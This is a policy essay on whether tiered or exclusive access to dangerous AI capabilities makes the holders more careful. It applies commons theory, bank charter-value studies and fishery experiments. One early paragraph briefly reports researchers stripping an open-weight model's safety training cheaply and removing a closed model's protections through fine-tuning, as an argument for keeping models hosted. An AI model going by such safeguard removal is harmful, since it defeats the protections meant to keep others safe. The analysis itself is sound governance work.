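# Tiered Access or Open Release: Do Restricted Rights Make Holders of Dangerous AI Capabilities More Careful?

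## What open, tiered and exclusive access mean

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A hospital's security team can use such a model to repair its systems before an attack, and a criminal can use it to break in. The model's developer has to decide who may use it and on what conditions. Models that can assist advanced biology raise the same problem.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the decision in April 2026 and gave a small group of organisations access to its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, under a scheme named Project Glasswing. By August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company had made the successor model available in its own security product and was planning to expand its programme for vetted security professionals.

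People with restricted access may well behave better than the public. That could be because the developer picked careful people, because it watches them, or because holding a scarce right makes them more careful. Someone designing an access scheme needs to know which, because the reason affects what they should spend money on.

### Four ways to release a capability

Open release means making a capability available to anyone without vetting. Its strongest form is "open weights", in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Anyone can then run and modify the model on their own machines.

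The developer can instead keep the weights and host the model, so users send it requests and receive answers. In a public service with safeguards, anyone may sign up, but the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests or adds filters that block them. Under tiered access, users must provide more proof of identity, purpose or security to get stronger capabilities. Developers usually run this as a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities or reduced safeguards that other users do not get.

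Exclusive access is a right that only a defined group has. It overlaps with tiered access, because a scheme's top tier is exclusive while outsiders cannot get the same capability elsewhere. Once a rival publishes an equally capable model, the top tier is no longer exclusive, even though the vetting continues. In all these schemes, a holder is a person or organisation with restricted access.

| Arrangement | Who may use the model | Who can see the use | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
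|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | The developer, as far as it keeps records | The developer | The developer |
| Tiered access | Vetted users, according to tier | The developer, which also knows who the user is | The developer | The developer, for one holder or for all |
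| Exclusive access | Members of a defined group | The developer, if it hosts the model | The developer, if it hosts the model | The developer, if it hosts the model |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer that hosts its model can still do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or retire the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The paper argues for tiers but grants that open weights have real benefits, including private use and independent auditing. Readers who prefer open release can still accept its account of what a developer loses by publishing, because the loss results from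 the download itself.

Hosting a model does not give the developer complete control either. Toh and Jain also describe researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain the model on their own examples. The provider could at least detect this and revoke their access. To see what users do, the provider also has to keep records. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires data retention from everyone enrolled, except that organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme internally without it.

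### The open fishery

The idea that an exclusive right might make people careful comes largely from the study of fisheries. A fishery is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that what one user takes is no longer there for the others. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, separates the stock, the resource itself, from the flow of units that people take out of it. Off the coast of Maine, for example, a lobster that one boat catches is gone for every other boat, but the lobster population lasts as long as the boats take no more, on average, than it replaces.

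Under open access, nobody can keep newcomers out. Maine's formal rules came close to this in the 1970s, when anyone who obtained a state licence could fish. Open access tends to lead to overexploitation. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the economist H. Scott Gordon traced this to the sea's resources yielding no economic rent, which is the surplus of the catch's value over the cost of catching it.

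A made-up lobster ground shows how the surplus disappears. Suppose each of *n* boats lands a catch worth 12 − *n* thousand dollars a season and costs 2 thousand to run. Five boats clear 5 thousand each, or 25 thousand together, which is the highest total profit possible. A sixth boat would still clear 4 thousand, so it joins, although the total falls to 24 thousand. Boats keep joining until there are ten and each only covers its costs. Karpoff (2021) explains in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* that one fisher's restraint is futile when that fisher cannot stop others from coming in.

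Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with the example of herders who each add animals to a pasture open to all, until they ruin it. Hardin did not mention Gordon, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, and his diagnosis was different. He blamed individual freedom and population growth in a finite world, and leaned towards coercion, whereas Gordon blamed the lack of exclusive rights, which suggests assigning some. Hardin later narrowed his claim to say that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin, which is the version in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

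The word "unmanaged" allows for much of what Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in 2009 for her work on shared resources, argued. Economists often model the herders as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of the 1990 book, Ostrom objected that the prisoners cannot change the rules, whereas people who share a pasture or a fishery often can. They can agree on limits and police one another. Ostrom did not think they always succeed, and the book examines failures too.

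An AI capability fits this picture imperfectly. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, sorts goods by how hard it is to exclude people and by how much one person's use subtracts from another's. It is easy to exclude people from a hosted model, and one customer's use doesn't reduce what is available to the next, apart from limits on computing time. That makes it similar to theatres and private clubs, which Ostrom calls toll goods. Published weights are closer to knowledge, a public good. In neither case do users deplete the model as boats deplete a lobster ground, so the fisher's reason for restraint does not automatically apply. A careless holder can still reduce other things, such as the safety of people who run vulnerable software or the developer's willingness to continue the programme for other participants.

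### Which rights a holder gets

The term "exclusive access" can also obscure how little a holder controls. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) divides property in a shared resource into five rights, and people may hold some of them without the others.

| Right | On a lobster ground | For a vetted AI customer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the ground | Yes |
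| Withdrawal | Take lobsters | Yes: obtain answers and code, for permitted purposes |
| Management | Set the rules on gear, places and seasons | In-house only: choose which staff or projects use the model |
| Exclusion | Decide who else may fish | No say over which other organisations get in |
| Transfer ("alienation") | Sell or lease the rights to manage and exclude | No, and no right to resell its own access either |

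The right-hand column follows from the terms of the two largest American programmes. According to its help page on Daybreak Trusted Access, OpenAI lets an organisation's owners decide which employees get the reduced safeguards, and forbids resale or third-party access. Anthropic likewise lets the customer's administrators assign users. Serving outside customers without approval is grounds for removal, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

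Schlager and Ostrom call someone with only the first two rights an authorised user. Adding the right of management makes that person a claimant, adding exclusion makes them a proprietor, and adding transfer makes them an owner. An AI customer is an authorised user with some minor administrative powers. In their account, the right of exclusion gives people a strong incentive to invest in a resource because it assures them that they will benefit from what their restraint saves. Authorised users did not write the rules and are less likely to accept them as necessary or legitimate. They may treat enforcement as a game and take as much as they can. An AI customer benefits from the exclusion of others but does not control it, and the developer could admit a thousand more organisations next month.

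Maine's lobster fishery allows a comparison between the two positions. The state issued licences, but lobstermen in many harbours also claimed nearby grounds as their own, decided who could fish there, and cut the ropes on intruders' traps. No law gave them that power at first, but where they could enforce their claims they were proprietors in practice. Schlager and Ostrom report data that Wilson and Acheson gathered from three well-defended grounds and three adjoining ones with loose boundaries. Boats on the defended grounds caught 60 percent more lobsters per trap hauled, and the density of lobsters there was 22 to 50 percent higher, depending on the season. Lobstermen on the defended grounds earned an average of $22,929 a year, compared with $16,449 on the others, although the income data cover only 27 lobstermen.

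The right to exclude may have made the lobstermen better stewards, but the defended grounds also had fewer boats per square mile, which leaves more lobsters for each trap however anyone fishes. Cutting ropes was a way to enforce that right. The best sign of changed conduct is that lobstermen on defended grounds spread their fishing more evenly over the year, while the others put much of their effort into the five months from August. Even so, nobody assigned the grounds at random, and some stretches of coast were easier to defend than others.

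### What counts as responsible use

A similar comparison for AI needs a definition of good conduct that an outsider can check, since every applicant will profess good intentions. Responsible use, as the term is used here, consists of four observable behaviours:

- **Permitted purpose.** The holder does only the work it has approval for. OpenAI, for example, limits security testing to systems that the user owns or has explicit authorisation to test.
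- **Secured access.** The holder prevents a stolen password or leaked key from handing the model to somebody else.
- **Reporting.** The holder tells the provider about misuse or leaks, and tells the people who maintain a piece of software about the flaws it finds there.
- **Follow-through.** The holder fixes the flaws that are its own to fix, and checks that the others have reached someone who can.

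A company can be careful in one way but not in another. It may guard its access well and test only its own systems, yet leave two hundred serious flaws unrepaired. The evidence of care also varies in quality. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. An attestation is a promise, so a login record or a dated software patch is stronger evidence because it shows what the holder did.

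Stewardship requires more than this. A steward restrains its own use and is willing to hold other holders to the rules, as the Maine lobstermen did by cutting away rule-breakers' traps. An organisation that already behaved this way when it applied for access is a good steward, but it did not become one because of that access.

### Three reasons for a lower incident rate

Invented numbers help to distinguish the explanations. Suppose half of the applicants to a programme are careful and would cause 20 incidents a year per 1,000 holders, while the other half are careless and would cause 100. A developer that admits everyone should expect 60 incidents a year per 1,000 holders.

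Now the developer vets applicants by track record, meaning verifiable evidence of past behaviour or performance, and admits only the careful half. The rate falls to 20, but this is a selection effect, because nobody's conduct has changed. The rejected applicants may also be causing incidents with some other tool, which the programme's figures would not include.

Next the developer monitors requests and blocks half of the incidents before they do harm, which lowers the rate to 10. This reduction is a control effect and would disappear if the monitoring stopped.

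Finally, suppose that holding the right makes the holders more careful. They now have something to lose and come to expect care from one another, so they cause half as many incidents as before, and the rate falls to 5. This last step is the stewardship effect, which is better conduct that occurs because the restricted right changed the holder's incentives, expectations or norms.

The incident rate falls twelvefold between the open programme and the finished one, from 60 to 5, but stewardship accounts for only a halving. Without it, the rate would still have fallen sixfold, to 10, and the developer could sincerely report that its trusted users behave far better than the public. A low incident rate among vetted holders is therefore weak evidence that access has made anyone more careful.

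Control and stewardship are harder to separate in practice than in the arithmetic, because a holder who fears losing access is responding both to the value of the right and to the chance that the provider will notice a violation. The distinction still affects where money should go. If careful conduct comes mostly from selection, it should go into vetting, and if it comes mostly from control, into monitoring. Only a stewardship effect would give a developer reason to think that granting a restricted right itself improves conduct, including conduct the provider cannot see. The main question for anyone who defends restricted access on the ground that it makes people responsible is whether this effect exists and how far it depends on the holder's track record.

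## Working out whether a holder has reason to be careful

A holder that values its access may be more careful in order to keep it, even if its character stays the same. How much carelessness this prevents depends on what the access is worth to the holder, how long it will last and how likely the provider is to notice a breach. Economists who study repeated dealings between the same parties combine these factors in a short calculation.

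### The incentive condition

Suppose access is worth *v* more to a holder in each period, say a quarter, than the next best tool. A benefit that arrives one period later is worth *d* times as much to the holder as the same benefit today, where *d* is between 0 and 1. The holder can gain *g* from one careless act, such as skipping a security control or probing a system it has no permission to test. With probability *p*, the provider detects the act and permanently expels the holder.

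The holder has this period's access either way, so it is risking only the later periods. Their value today is

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*).

The holder loses this amount with probability *p*, so care pays if

*g* ≤ *dpv*/(1 − *d*).

The same condition applies to a holder that considers being careless in every period. Always being careful is worth *v*/(1 − *d*), and always being careless is worth (*v* + *g*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)), so care is worth at least as much exactly when the inequality above holds.

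If *v* = 100, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.05, future access is worth 900 to the holder, and a 5 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 45. The holder will therefore take any shortcut that is worth more than 45 to it and refuse any that is worth less. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of future access | Largest gain the holder will forgo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 45 |
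| An open substitute cuts the value of access to 20 a period | 180 | 9 |
| Exclusivity lasts six periods in all, and access is worthless afterwards | 369 | 18 |
| The holder discounts the future heavily (*d* = 0.5) | 100 | 5 |
| The provider detects one careless act in a hundred | 900 | 9 |
| The provider also expels careful holders by mistake, with probability 0.02 a period | 763 | 23 |

The threshold is 18 only in the first of the six periods, when five are still to come. It falls to 4.5 by the fifth period and to zero in the sixth, because the holder then has no future access to protect. More realistically, access would keep some value after a rival publishes a similar model. If it is worth 20 a period from then on, the threshold starts at about 24 and settles at 9. A holder that expects an open model to catch up soon therefore has less reason to be careful today.

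Mistaken expulsions weaken the incentive to be careful. They reduce what a careful holder can expect to keep, and they narrow the gap between careful and careless holders' risks of expulsion, here from five percentage points to three.

The first two rows of the table show what exclusivity adds when monitoring stays the same. A holder whose best shortcut gains it less than 9 is careful with or without an open substitute, and one that could gain more than 45 is careless in both cases. The stewardship effect in this model comes only from the holders in between, who are careful when they have exclusivity and careless when there is an open substitute. If the possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 100, exclusivity raises the share of careful holders from 9 to 45 percent. If nearly all the gains are below 9, exclusivity has almost no effect, because those holders would be careful anyway.

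This comparison assumes that exclusivity doesn't change the gain from carelessness. That is reasonable for a holder that saves staff time by skipping login controls, since the time saved doesn't depend on what rivals have published. It is wrong for a holder tempted to resell its access, because nobody pays for smuggled access to a model when they can download an equally good one. With the numbers above, the holder does better by being careful when the gain from carelessness is at most 45 percent of one period's value. If exclusivity multiplies both the gain and the value by five, their ratio doesn't change, so the holder's choice stays the same.

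The chance of detection, *p*, also differs between duties. A provider that hosts the model has some chance of noticing forbidden requests, but it may never learn whether a holder repaired the flaws it found. A valuable right makes monitoring more effective but cannot replace it, because the threshold is zero whenever *p* is zero.

### When others' misuse can end the programme

So far we have assumed that a careful holder keeps its access, but a serious incident at another organisation could lead the developer or a government to close the whole programme. Suppose that misuse by others ends everyone's access with probability 0.1 in each period. The programme then has a 90 percent chance of surviving to the next period, so the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Future access is worth 426 instead of 900, and the threshold falls from 45 to about 21.

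If holders can't influence one another, shared punishment makes each of them less careful, because a careful holder may still lose its right through another's actions.

If the developer closes the programme whenever it catches anyone, a holder's reason to be careful depends on what it expects the other members to do. Two careless members who each face a 5 percent chance of detection create a closure risk of nearly 10 percent. A holder that could gain 30 from a shortcut will be careful if it believes that all the others are careful, since the threshold is then 45, but careless if it believes that two of them are not. The same rules can therefore support a careful group or a careless one, depending on what the members expect of each other when the programme begins.

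The result changes if holders can watch and restrain one another. If this cuts the risk of closure from 0.1 to 0.02 a period, future access is worth 747 to each of them, and the threshold recovers to about 37. They might also notice breaches that the provider would miss, which would raise *p* and increase the threshold further.

But somebody has to do the watching. In a group of 50, the lower risk is worth 321 to each holder and about 16,000 to the whole group. If watching costs 1,000, the group should do it, but no single holder gains enough to do it alone. Maine's lobstermen could see a stranger's traps and cut them loose. A customer of a hosted AI model normally can't see what other customers ask for and has no power to stop them, so shared punishment would give it a reason to police the others but no means of doing so. A developer that wants holders to police each other would have to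 provide the means, for instance by sharing incident reports and letting holders raise complaints.

### Who bears the harm

Fisheries are a poor guide to dangerous AI capabilities in one important respect. Overfishing hurts the people who fish. In the made-up lobster ground, the sixth boat cost each of the other five $1,000. A single owner of all the boats would bear those losses and so avoid them. Exclusive rights work in a fishery partly because whoever decides how much to take then bears more of such losses.

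Misuse of an AI capability mostly hurts outsiders. Suppose a security firm stores attack code carelessly, and the expected damage to hospitals is 500. The firm bears almost none of this damage whether it is the only holder or one of ten thousand, so excluding other firms does not make it take the hospitals' losses into account. Some holders do have a direct stake. For example, a software company that finds flaws in its own product would suffer if they leaked. In most cases, though, the holders' shared interest is in keeping permission to use the model, and harm to outsiders affects them only through loss of access, legal liability or their own norms.

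Liability and norms can be added to the condition. Let *F* be what the holder must pay if someone traces the harm to it, and let *c* be the cost it attaches to acting irresponsibly, whether through guilt, professional pride or the disapproval of its own staff. If detection leads to both expulsion and payment, care pays when

*g* ≤ *c* + *p*(*F* + *dv*/(1 − *d*)).

With the original numbers, full liability for damage of 500 would raise the threshold from 45 to 70. A firm with 100 in assets could not pay that much, so its threshold would rise only to 50.

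Expulsion has a similar limit. Even if the provider detected every careless act, the most it could take from this holder is future access worth 900, whether the damage was 500 or 5 million. Expulsion may therefore deter a holder from neglecting its login controls but be far too weak to deter one that could sell a catastrophic capability. For such capabilities, a provider needs to prevent the act because it cannot impose a penalty as large as the harm.

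The norm term *c* is the only term not multiplied by *p*, so norms are the holder's only reason to be careful when nobody is watching.

### What happened when bank licences lost value

Banking can be used to test whether a valuable licence makes its holder careful, and it resembles AI access more closely than fishing does. When a government insures deposits, depositors have little reason to care how the bank uses their money. The bank's owners keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, while the insurer covers much of the loss if it fails. Economists call this moral hazard. As with misuse of an AI model, much of the harm falls on someone other than the risk-taker.

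The owners do lose the bank's charter value, also called franchise value, which is the present value of the future profits the bank could have expected. It corresponds to *dv*/(1 − *d*) in the incentive condition. In the United States, charters were valuable partly because the law kept competitors out. States limited the opening of branches and kept out banks from other states, but most of these barriers fell between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996, *Banks with Something to Lose*).

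Michael Keeley used charter value to explain why deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Keeley tested whether competition had reduced charter values and whether banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The 1988 working-paper version pooled data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. Keeley estimated charter value from the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value, and measured risk by the interest rate the company paid on large certificates of deposit and by its ratio of capital to assets at market value. Companies with more charter value took less risk. The timing also fits, since American bank failures in the 1980s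 averaged almost 100 a year, the highest rate in fifty years.

Demsetz and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 100 holding companies from 1986 to 1994 and measured risk by how much their share prices moved from week to week. An increase in franchise value equal to 1 percent of assets was associated with about 3.6 percent less risk. A company whose franchise value was 5 percent of its assets was therefore about 18 percent less risky than a similar company with none.

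Cautious managers might build more valuable banks, which would be a selection effect. Demsetz and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at changes within each company over time, and still found about 2.9 percent less risk for each extra point of franchise value. The companies with more to lose held more capital and spread their lending over more types of loan, but did not lend less.

There are other reasons to be wary of these estimates. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, notes that a falling share price tends to make a share more volatile and reduces the usual measure of franchise value, so volatility can rise as measured franchise value falls even when no bank has changed its behaviour. Gan also lists earlier studies whose results depended on the years they covered, and one in which well-capitalised banks did not behave as the theory predicts.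 The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* explains that a valuable franchise can even make a bank safer without making it more careful, because the franchise can hedge against changes in interest rates.

Gan's own test is more convincing because it uses a shock that the lenders did not cause. The Texas real estate market crashed because oil prices collapsed in 1986 and a new tax law made property less attractive. The crash wiped out the current profits of the state's thrifts, lenders that specialise in home mortgages. Thrifts with good prospects still had future profits to protect, but owners of thrifts with poor prospects had little left to lose and therefore a reason to gamble with insured money.

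The thrifts did split in this way. Gan measured franchise value by a thrift's profits before the crash, and risk by its direct investment in property and its borrowing through brokers, who raised deposits across the country at high interest rates. The lower a thrift's franchise value, the more likely it was to increase its risk. Thrifts with fewer local competitors also had higher franchise values to begin with, so the study supports both the claim that exclusivity raises franchise value and the claim that franchise value encourages prudence. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, likewise found that added competition after the removal of state banking restrictions reduced banks' profits, and that the banks then took more risk.

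Some economists doubt that protected banks are safer. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence and called it "mixed". They also argued that the theory overlooks the bank's borrowers. A bank with few competitors can charge more for its loans, and a borrower who owes more interest has more reason to take risks.

An invented example shows why. A business borrows 100 and can choose a safe project that returns 125 or a risky one that returns 140 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the risky project fails, the business goes bankrupt and repays nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the owner 20 and the risky one leaves 17.5 on average, so the owner chooses the safe project. At 15 percent, the figures are 10 and 12.5, so the owner chooses the risky one. The bank with the valuable charter, which charges the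 higher rate, therefore ends up with the riskier loans. De Nicolo and Boyd (2003) made an earlier version of the argument in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, where they complained that the charter-value theory had encouraged regulators to favour mergers that reduced competition in response to instability.

Something similar could happen with AI access. A security firm with exclusive use of a powerful model might guard it perfectly but charge so much for audits that small hospitals go without and their software stays unrepaired. The firm would have a clean record without making the public any safer. A developer that restricts access to encourage care should therefore also check what holders charge and whom they serve.

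On balance, the banking evidence moderately supports the idea that people protect a valuable licence. Its support is weaker for AI schemes, because a bank that gambles and fails usually loses its charter whether or not a supervisor was watching, while an AI holder loses its access only if someone detects the misuse. The banking studies thus show the effect of *v* when *p* is high, and the effect may be smaller in a programme that seldom checks.

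### Norms and the feeling of ownership

Holders may also take care because they feel responsible (*c* in the extended condition). One possible source of this responsibility is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" whether or not one legally owns it. *Caring for the Commons* (Peck, Kirk and colleagues, 2020) reports four studies in which strengthening psychological ownership led people to take better care of public places, or to say that they would.

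*From Tragedy to Benefit of the Commons* (Shu and Peck, 2021) reports the most striking experiment, which took place at a lake where people rent kayaks. Staff told every customer that it was common practice to pick up floating rubbish, and asked a randomly chosen group to make up a nickname for the lake before setting out. The researchers had anchored sandals and water bottles where the kayakers would pass, and watched through binoculars. Of the 54 people who had named the lake, 22 (41 percent) tried to pick up the rubbish, compared with 6 of the other 81 (7 percent).

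The effect is surprisingly large for such a small request, and the experiment has weaknesses. It ended early, leaving groups of unequal size, because powerboat owners complained about the anchored rubbish. In the researchers' analysis, the feeling of ownership accounted for only about a third of the difference between the groups. People who were asked for a nickname may also have inferred that someone cared about the lake and might be interested in how they treated it.

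A second field experiment found a similar pattern with money. Skiers at a state park who planned their route on a map were 2.5 times as likely to add a dollar donation to their rental fee, according to *Simple, No-Cost Ways to Help the Public Care for the Commons* (Weingarden, 2020). In the other two studies, people only imagined visiting a park. A sign welcoming them to "YOUR Park" made them more generous, but less so when they also imagined a sign telling them they were visitor number 22,452 that week. Peck and colleagues attribute this to diffused responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when many others could. A programme with thousands of members might have the same problem.

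What people feel they own also matters. Shu and Peck had 123 students design their own banknotes for a game in which each player starts with ten notes and decides how many to put into a common pot, which is then doubled and divided equally among four players. The group did best if everyone gave, but each player did best by keeping everything. Players gave an average of 4.3 notes when all the notes were plain and 5.6 when the notes paid out from the pot carried their own design, so feeling that the shared resource was theirs made them more generous. They gave only 3.4 when their starting notes carried their design. Feeling ownership of their own share appeared to make them less generous, although this drop could be due to chance.

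Exclusive access to an AI model might make a company more careful or less careful. A company that sees the access programme as partly its own may report a leak to protect it, while one that sees its access as an advantage over competitors may keep quiet about flaws that others need to know about. Calling members "trusted partners" doesn't determine which view they will take.

Giving holders some say in the rules might make them more careful. In another of Shu and Peck's studies, people imagined a fishpond in a public park and decided how much of a $6 payment from fishing fees to put back into it. Those told they were on the committee that ran the pond felt more ownership and put back $3.86 on average, compared with $3.11 for those who weren't told this. Customers of the large AI access programmes have very little control of this sort.

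Enforcement can also damage norms. Shu and Peck cite field experiments by Juan-Camilo Cardenas in which outside penalties weakened cooperation and left groups worse off. In the incentive condition, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 9 to the threshold. If the extra checking makes holders feel distrusted and lowers *c* by more than 9, they become less careful on balance. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI holders, so this risk is a reason to involve holders in designing the checks rather than to drop the checks.

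The ownership experiments are best read as evidence that small changes in framing can prompt small acts of care. Picking up a bottle from a kayak takes a few seconds and giving a dollar is a small expense, but repairing flaws might take a company months of work. The experiments also studied individuals for an afternoon or less, while an AI holder is usually an organisation whose staff change and whose managers have targets to meet. A developer would take a large risk by relying on a feeling of ownership to restrain a holder with much to gain from misuse.

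## What fisheries experiments show about exclusive rights

Chile's fishing associations provide a longer test of shared ownership than an afternoon experiment on a lake. In the late 1990s the government began giving them exclusive rights to harvest shellfish and other seabed species along particular stretches of coast. Economists call these territorial use rights in fisheries, or TURFs. An association with a TURF must survey the stock every year at its own expense and decide how its members will harvest it (Chávez, Murphy and Stranlund 2019, *Co-enforcement of Common Pool Resources*). The most valuable species is loco, a sea snail also known as Chilean abalone.

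Some of these associations also fish for hake, which has a quota. But the authorities enforce the quota poorly and the boundaries of the stock are unclear, so in practice the fishery is close to open access. The same fisher may therefore share an exclusive right to one species while competing with almost anyone for hake.

### One game with two names for the catch

Rivera-Hechem, Guzmán and colleagues (2021) used this overlap in *Effects of experience with access regimes on stewardship behaviors of small-scale fishers*. They recruited 120 fishers from five associations that caught both species. Two associations had managed their TURFs comparatively well and three comparatively badly, according to an index that combined outside assessments with members' pride in the TURF, their compliance with its rules and the trend in its annual quotas.

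Within each association, the researchers randomly assigned half of the fishers to a game about loco and half to a game about hake. The two games had the same rules and payments. The instructions differed only in the words for the catch and the activity, and in the named enforcement authority, which was the association's own board for loco and the National Fisheries Service for hake.

Each fisher played anonymously in a group of five and could not talk to the others. In every round each player received a quota of 100 units and privately chose how many extra units to take, from 0 to 50. If *x*ᵢ is the number of extra units that player *i* takes, the player's payment for the round is

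(100 + *x*ᵢ − ½ × the sum of the other four players' extra units) × 10 Chilean pesos.

If everyone keeps to the quota, each player earns 100 units. If everyone takes 50 extra units, each player gains 50 but loses 100, half of the 200 extra units the other four take, and so earns 50. A lone violator earns 150 and leaves each of the others with 75. Each extra unit therefore earns the taker one unit and reduces the others' combined earnings by two. Players who care only about money should always take the full 50, whatever the others do and whatever the catch is called.

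After ten rounds, the researchers introduced peer enforcement without warning. In each of the next ten rounds, the software picked two players as inspectors and showed each what one other player had taken. An inspector who saw a violation could report it, and the violator then lost the whole harvest for that round. Inspectors received 250 pesos for the job but had to pay 250 pesos to report a violation, so a selfish inspector would never report one.

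The researchers measured compliance as the share of the 50 extra units that a player left alone.

| | High-performing, loco | High-performing, hake | Low-performing, loco | Low-performing, hake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean compliance | 72% | 44% | 57% | 49% |
| Mean probability of reporting a violation | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Fishers from the high-performing associations exceeded their quota by an average of 14 units when the game was about loco and 28 when it was about hake, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). Ten of the 30 who played the loco version never exceeded their quota, compared with two of the 30 who played the hake version (corrected p = 0.042). In the low-performing associations, the gap of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant.

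In the games about loco, compliance was 72 percent in the high-performing associations and 57 percent in the others, a significant difference (corrected p = 0.02), but the difference was not significant in the games about hake. In a regression on group averages, compliance in the high-performing associations' loco games was 19.8 points higher than in the other three combinations of association type and species (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 29.6).

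The evidence on reporting is weaker. Inspectors from high-performing associations reported 70 percent of the loco violations they saw and 41 percent of the hake violations, but the p-value for this difference rises from 0.03 to 0.11 after correction. In the regression, the combination of loco and high performance adds an estimated 0.24 to the probability of reporting, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.46. The clearest result comes from the loco version, where inspectors from high-performing associations reported violations more than twice as often as those from low-performing ones (corrected p = 0.02).

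Peer enforcement did not significantly raise average compliance in any of the four combinations, but it did stop a decline among the high-performing associations in the loco game. Their compliance started at 80 percent and fell to about 60 percent by the tenth round (corrected p < 0.01), then recovered once inspections began and stayed high until the end. The seized harvests left every type of group poorer overall. The high-performing associations lost the most in this game, although their losses shrank as it went on.

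### Why the name of the catch mattered

Players within each association were randomly assigned to loco or hake, so a selection effect cannot explain the gap between the two. The rules on inspections and penalties were also the same. The future value of exclusive access, *v* in the incentive condition, cannot explain the gap either, because the game paid equally under both names. The remaining explanation is what the fishers expected of one another and what they thought was right.

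Both seem to have played a part. In the first ten rounds of the loco game, fishers from high-performing associations tended to match what the others had done in the previous round, with a slight bias in their own favour. If the members of such a group expect care from each other, they start out careful and slowly become less so. After peer enforcement began, the fishers mostly complied whatever the others had done. Rivera-Hechem and colleagues suggest that this was because they could report violators instead of overharvesting in return.

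The financial risk of being reported was not quite enough to explain this compliance. A fisher who takes the full 50 extra units while everyone else complies risks a harvest of 150 units, so the chance of losing it must be at least one in three to make the violation unprofitable. With two inspectors and five players, the chance of an inspection is 40 percent, so inspectors would have to report at least 83 percent of violations. In the strictest groups they reported 70 percent, which made the expected loss about 42 units against a gain of 50. The researchers concluded that the fishers had probably internalised a norm of keeping to the quota, but they also consider that some may instead have overestimated the risk.

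For AI access, the result suggests that belonging to a well-run exclusive group can make people more careful even when their financial incentives stay the same. A real exclusive right, which also has future value, could have a larger effect than the one observed in the game.

Exclusive rights may not explain this result. The experiment randomised the name of the fishery, not who held exclusive rights, and loco and hake also differ in ways unrelated to access. Divers collect loco by hand, while hake boats use nets and longlines. Loco collapsed in the 1980s and has improved under the TURF system, whereas hake began to decline in the early 2000s and remains unstable. A fisher who expects hake to collapse anyway may see no reason to spare them.

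The experiment also changed the name of the enforcement authority, which complicates the comparison. Fishers may obey their own board, or report to it, more readily than they would a national agency. If so, some of the gap reflects which authority enforced the rules, and a developer that vets its users but does all the enforcement itself would not get that part of the benefit. The researchers considered varying the species and the authority separately but decided against it because some combinations would not exist in real life.

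The low-performing associations provide a good answer to the general worry about differences between the fisheries. They caught the same two species under the same laws, so if diving or the history of the stocks explained the gap, it should have appeared among them too. This supports the researchers' view that access regimes account for at least part of the gap. However, the low-performing associations showed an 8-point gap that was not statistically significant but is compatible with a modest real effect. By definition, they had also had a worse experience with loco.

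The main tests compared individual fishers, 30 in each combination, but these fishers played in groups and reacted to one another. They also came from only two successful associations and three less successful ones, so an unusual history in one association could have strongly influenced the results. Rivera-Hechem and colleagues say that they cannot establish a causal link between exclusive rights and stewardship.

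All five associations held exclusive rights, but only the two with a good record had members who took clearly more care in the loco game than in the hake game. This is the most useful finding for someone designing an access scheme. One explanation is that years of successful management taught the members to trust each other. Another is that these associations were already better organised and would have made almost any scheme work. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, partly because the performance index measured compliance with the TURF's rules, among other things. Either way, the experiment gives a developer no grounds to expect that exclusive access alone will make a poorly run organisation careful.

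### Who sets the limit

A TURF also gives its holders a say in the rules, which Schlager and Ostrom treat as a right separate from exclusion. Gallier, Langbein and Vance (2016) studied this right in *That's my Turf*, a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW. They ran a fishing game with 695 people in 17 villages on and around the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, where an environmental organisation was planning to introduce TURFs. The game had no excluded outsiders and no open-access version, so it cannot measure the effect of exclusivity.

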